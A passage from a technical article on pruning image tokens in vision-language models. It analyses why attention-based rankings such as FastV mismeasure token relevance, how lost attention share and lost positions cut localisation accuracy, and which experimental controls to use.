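$$o' - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - v)$$

The size of the change depends on the token's weight and on how far its value lies from the head's original output $o$. Deleting a token whose value is close to $o$ changes the output little, even if its weight is high, because the other tokens together supply nearly the same value.

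| | Weight $a$ | Distance from $o$ to $v$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Token B | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.051 |

In this invented example, token A gets twenty times as much attention as token B, so FastV would keep A, even though deleting B changes the output twice as much.

Attention sinks are a special case. If a sink has attention weight $a$ and a value vector close to zero, deleting it changes the output from $o$ to $o' = o/(1-a)$. The output keeps its direction but gets longer, because every other token now has a larger weight. With $a = 0.5$, its length doubles. This may be part of why Chen and colleagues' model broke down when they deleted half of the system prompt, because the attention it had been absorbing shifted to the remaining tokens.

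The formula extends to a set of deleted tokens. If they have total weight $A$ and weighted average value $\bar v$, the change is $\frac{A}{1-A}(o - \bar v)$. Deleting a set can have a small effect even if deleting any one of its tokens alone would have a noticeable one, because the tokens' differences from $o$ can cancel. The effect can also be large even if each token has a tiny weight.

Even a large change in the output need not affect the answer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to this head's output. For small changes, the log-probability then moves by about

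$$g^\top(o' - o) = \frac{a}{1-a}\; g^\top(o - v)$$

The effect of removing a token is zero if the resulting change points in a direction that the answer doesn't depend on. FastV's score is the attention weight $a$ averaged over heads, and it doesn't include $v$ or $g$. It would track the effect of removal well only if the other factors varied little between tokens.

Song and colleagues provide some evidence that tokens with similar attention differ in their effects. They added noise to pictures and made other harmless changes, and measured how much the encoder's attention to each token varied. They compared groups of tokens with similar average attention. Removing the tokens with unstable attention did less damage than removing the stable ones, even though the unstable group had slightly more attention on average (0.0029 against 0.0024 in the comparison with 128 tokens). The unstable group's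 scores were also more spread out, so it may have included a few sinks that the model could lose with little effect.

### Good tokens and poor accuracy

Inferring from a large loss of accuracy that the kept tokens were irrelevant is also problematic. *CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same change in a head's output. It treats pruning as choosing which tokens to keep, and how to adjust their attention, to minimize the expected value of $\lVert o' - o \rVert^2$.

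They group the tokens into image and text. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention that goes to the image, $u_I$ the weighted average value of the image tokens, and $u_T$ that of the text tokens. After pruning, the image's share is $\alpha'$ and the kept image tokens have the average $u_S$. The outputs are

$$o = \alpha\,u_I + (1-\alpha)\,u_T, \qquad o' = \alpha'\,u_S + (1-\alpha')\,u_T$$

and their difference splits into two parts:

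$$o' - o = \alpha\,(u_S - u_I) + (\alpha' - \alpha)(u_S - u_T)$$

The term with $u_S - u_I$ is the error from summarising the image with fewer tokens. The term with $\alpha' - \alpha$ appears because discarding image tokens also discards the attention they received, so the text gets a larger share of what remains.

Suppose the image receives 30 per cent of a head's attention, spread equally over its tokens, and we keep a tenth of those tokens, with an average exactly equal to the original. The kept tokens summarize the image perfectly, but the image's share of attention falls to $0.03/0.73$, or about 4 per cent, so the head barely uses the image, however well we chose the tokens.

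In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the measured fall is milder. With about 90 per cent of the image tokens pruned, the image's share in the middle layers dropped to between 51 and 64 per cent of its previous value with every selection method, including random choice.

Jiang and colleagues restore the image tokens' share of attention by adding $\ln(N/k)$ to the raw attention score of each kept image token, where $k$ of $N$ image tokens remain. If a tenth of them remain, this multiplies each kept image token's weight by about ten before the softmax normalises it. The relative weights among the kept image tokens stay the same.

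With the same kept tokens, this adjustment raised average localisation accuracy from 26.8 to 66.8, while question-answering accuracy hardly changed, from 78.7 to 78.3. Localisation accuracy rose even when the kept tokens were chosen at random, from 18.8 to 38.6. The kept tokens already contained much of the information needed to find the objects, but the pruned model wasn't using it before the adjustment.

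Accuracy can also fall because the kept tokens lose their original positions. FEATHER's localisation average falls from 39.3 to 5.3 when Endo and colleagues shuffle the positions of its image tokens. They also tested VisionZip and FasterVLM, which select tokens by the vision encoder's attention and don't preserve the original positions. These scored 8.5 and 5.7 on localisation, though both did better than FastV on open-ended questions. Endo and colleagues expect that the missing positions explain the low scores, which would make the scores weak evidence about whether the methods chose relevant tokens.

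The earlier bound on $c$ was therefore too strict. FastV preserves positions but loses attention share, which may account for some of its 88.9 per cent loss on RefCOCO. The bound limits how often the model could use the information it needed from the kept tokens, but those tokens may have contained that information more often.

Minimising the change in output doesn't measure relevance either. On localisation, the adjustment reduced the allocation error from 13.6 to 3.8 per cent of the output's squared length, and accuracy rose by 29.9 points. On question answering, the same adjustment raised accuracy by 1.5 points. How much a given change affects the answer depends on the task, which is consistent with the role of the gradient $g$ in the formula above.

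### Controls for a pruning experiment

The most basic control is to keep the same number of tokens at random. This loses about as much attention share as the method under test, so a difference in accuracy between the two is easier to attribute to which tokens were kept. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about a tenth of the image tokens left. HAWK ranks tokens by text-to-image attention but gives more weight to the heads that matter most for accuracy.

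| Selection | Question answering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Random | 64.2 | 18.8 |
| FastV | 44.0 | 3.2 |
| HAWK | 77.1 | 7.6 |

HAWK beats random choice by 13 points on question answering but loses to it by 11 on localisation. Jiang and colleagues attribute the localisation result to clustering of the tokens that get the most attention from the text, which means that methods that keep those tokens leave much of the picture uncovered. With milder pruning that kept a quarter of the tokens, FastV scored 26.6 on localisation and random choice scored 54.4.

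HAWK's accuracy on questions is still some evidence that it kept relevant tokens. It scored 79.9 on TextVQA, against 84.3 without pruning, and could hardly have done so if its selection usually missed the writing in the images. Accuracy is reasonable evidence that a ranking finds relevant tokens for a given kind of question when the benchmark depends on a small part of the image and the selection clearly beats a random one. Localisation tasks are useful for the same reason, as long as the pruned model keeps its position numbers and its attention to the image.

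Comparing a ranking with random selection is not enough to separate the effect of content from that of position, because random selection spreads tokens evenly and most rankings don't. A simple fix is to save the positions the ranking keeps for each picture and question, then run the model on each example with the positions saved from a different one.

| Positions kept | What they can still depend on |
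|---|---|
| Chosen for this picture and question | Question, picture, positional bias |
| Chosen for another question about this picture | Picture, positional bias |
| Chosen for another picture | Positional bias |
| Random | None of these |

The drop in accuracy from the first row to the second measures what the question contributed, and the drop from the second to the third measures what the picture contributed. If FastV did no better with its own selections than with those from other pictures, its attention scores would have provided no information beyond position. Swapping selections preserves both the average height of the kept tokens and their clustering, while matching the number of tokens per image row would not preserve the clustering. Selections should be swapped only between pictures of the same shape, so that padding stays in the same place.

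Any ranking from a deep layer should also be tested by giving the model only the selected tokens from the start, as in Endo and colleagues' second run. If the other tokens are removed only at that layer, the model may already have used them, which would make the selection look better than it is.

Finally, researchers should report accuracy by the position of the object. RefCOCO provides bounding boxes, so they can group examples by the object's vertical position and compare the pruned and unpruned models in each group. If positional bias causes the losses, the pruned model's accuracy should be close to the unpruned model's for objects at the bottom and fall sharply towards the top. If the loss of attention share causes them, accuracy should fall by a similar proportion at every height. An overall average doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it could stay the same after a correction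 that raised accuracy for objects at the top and lowered it for those at the bottom.
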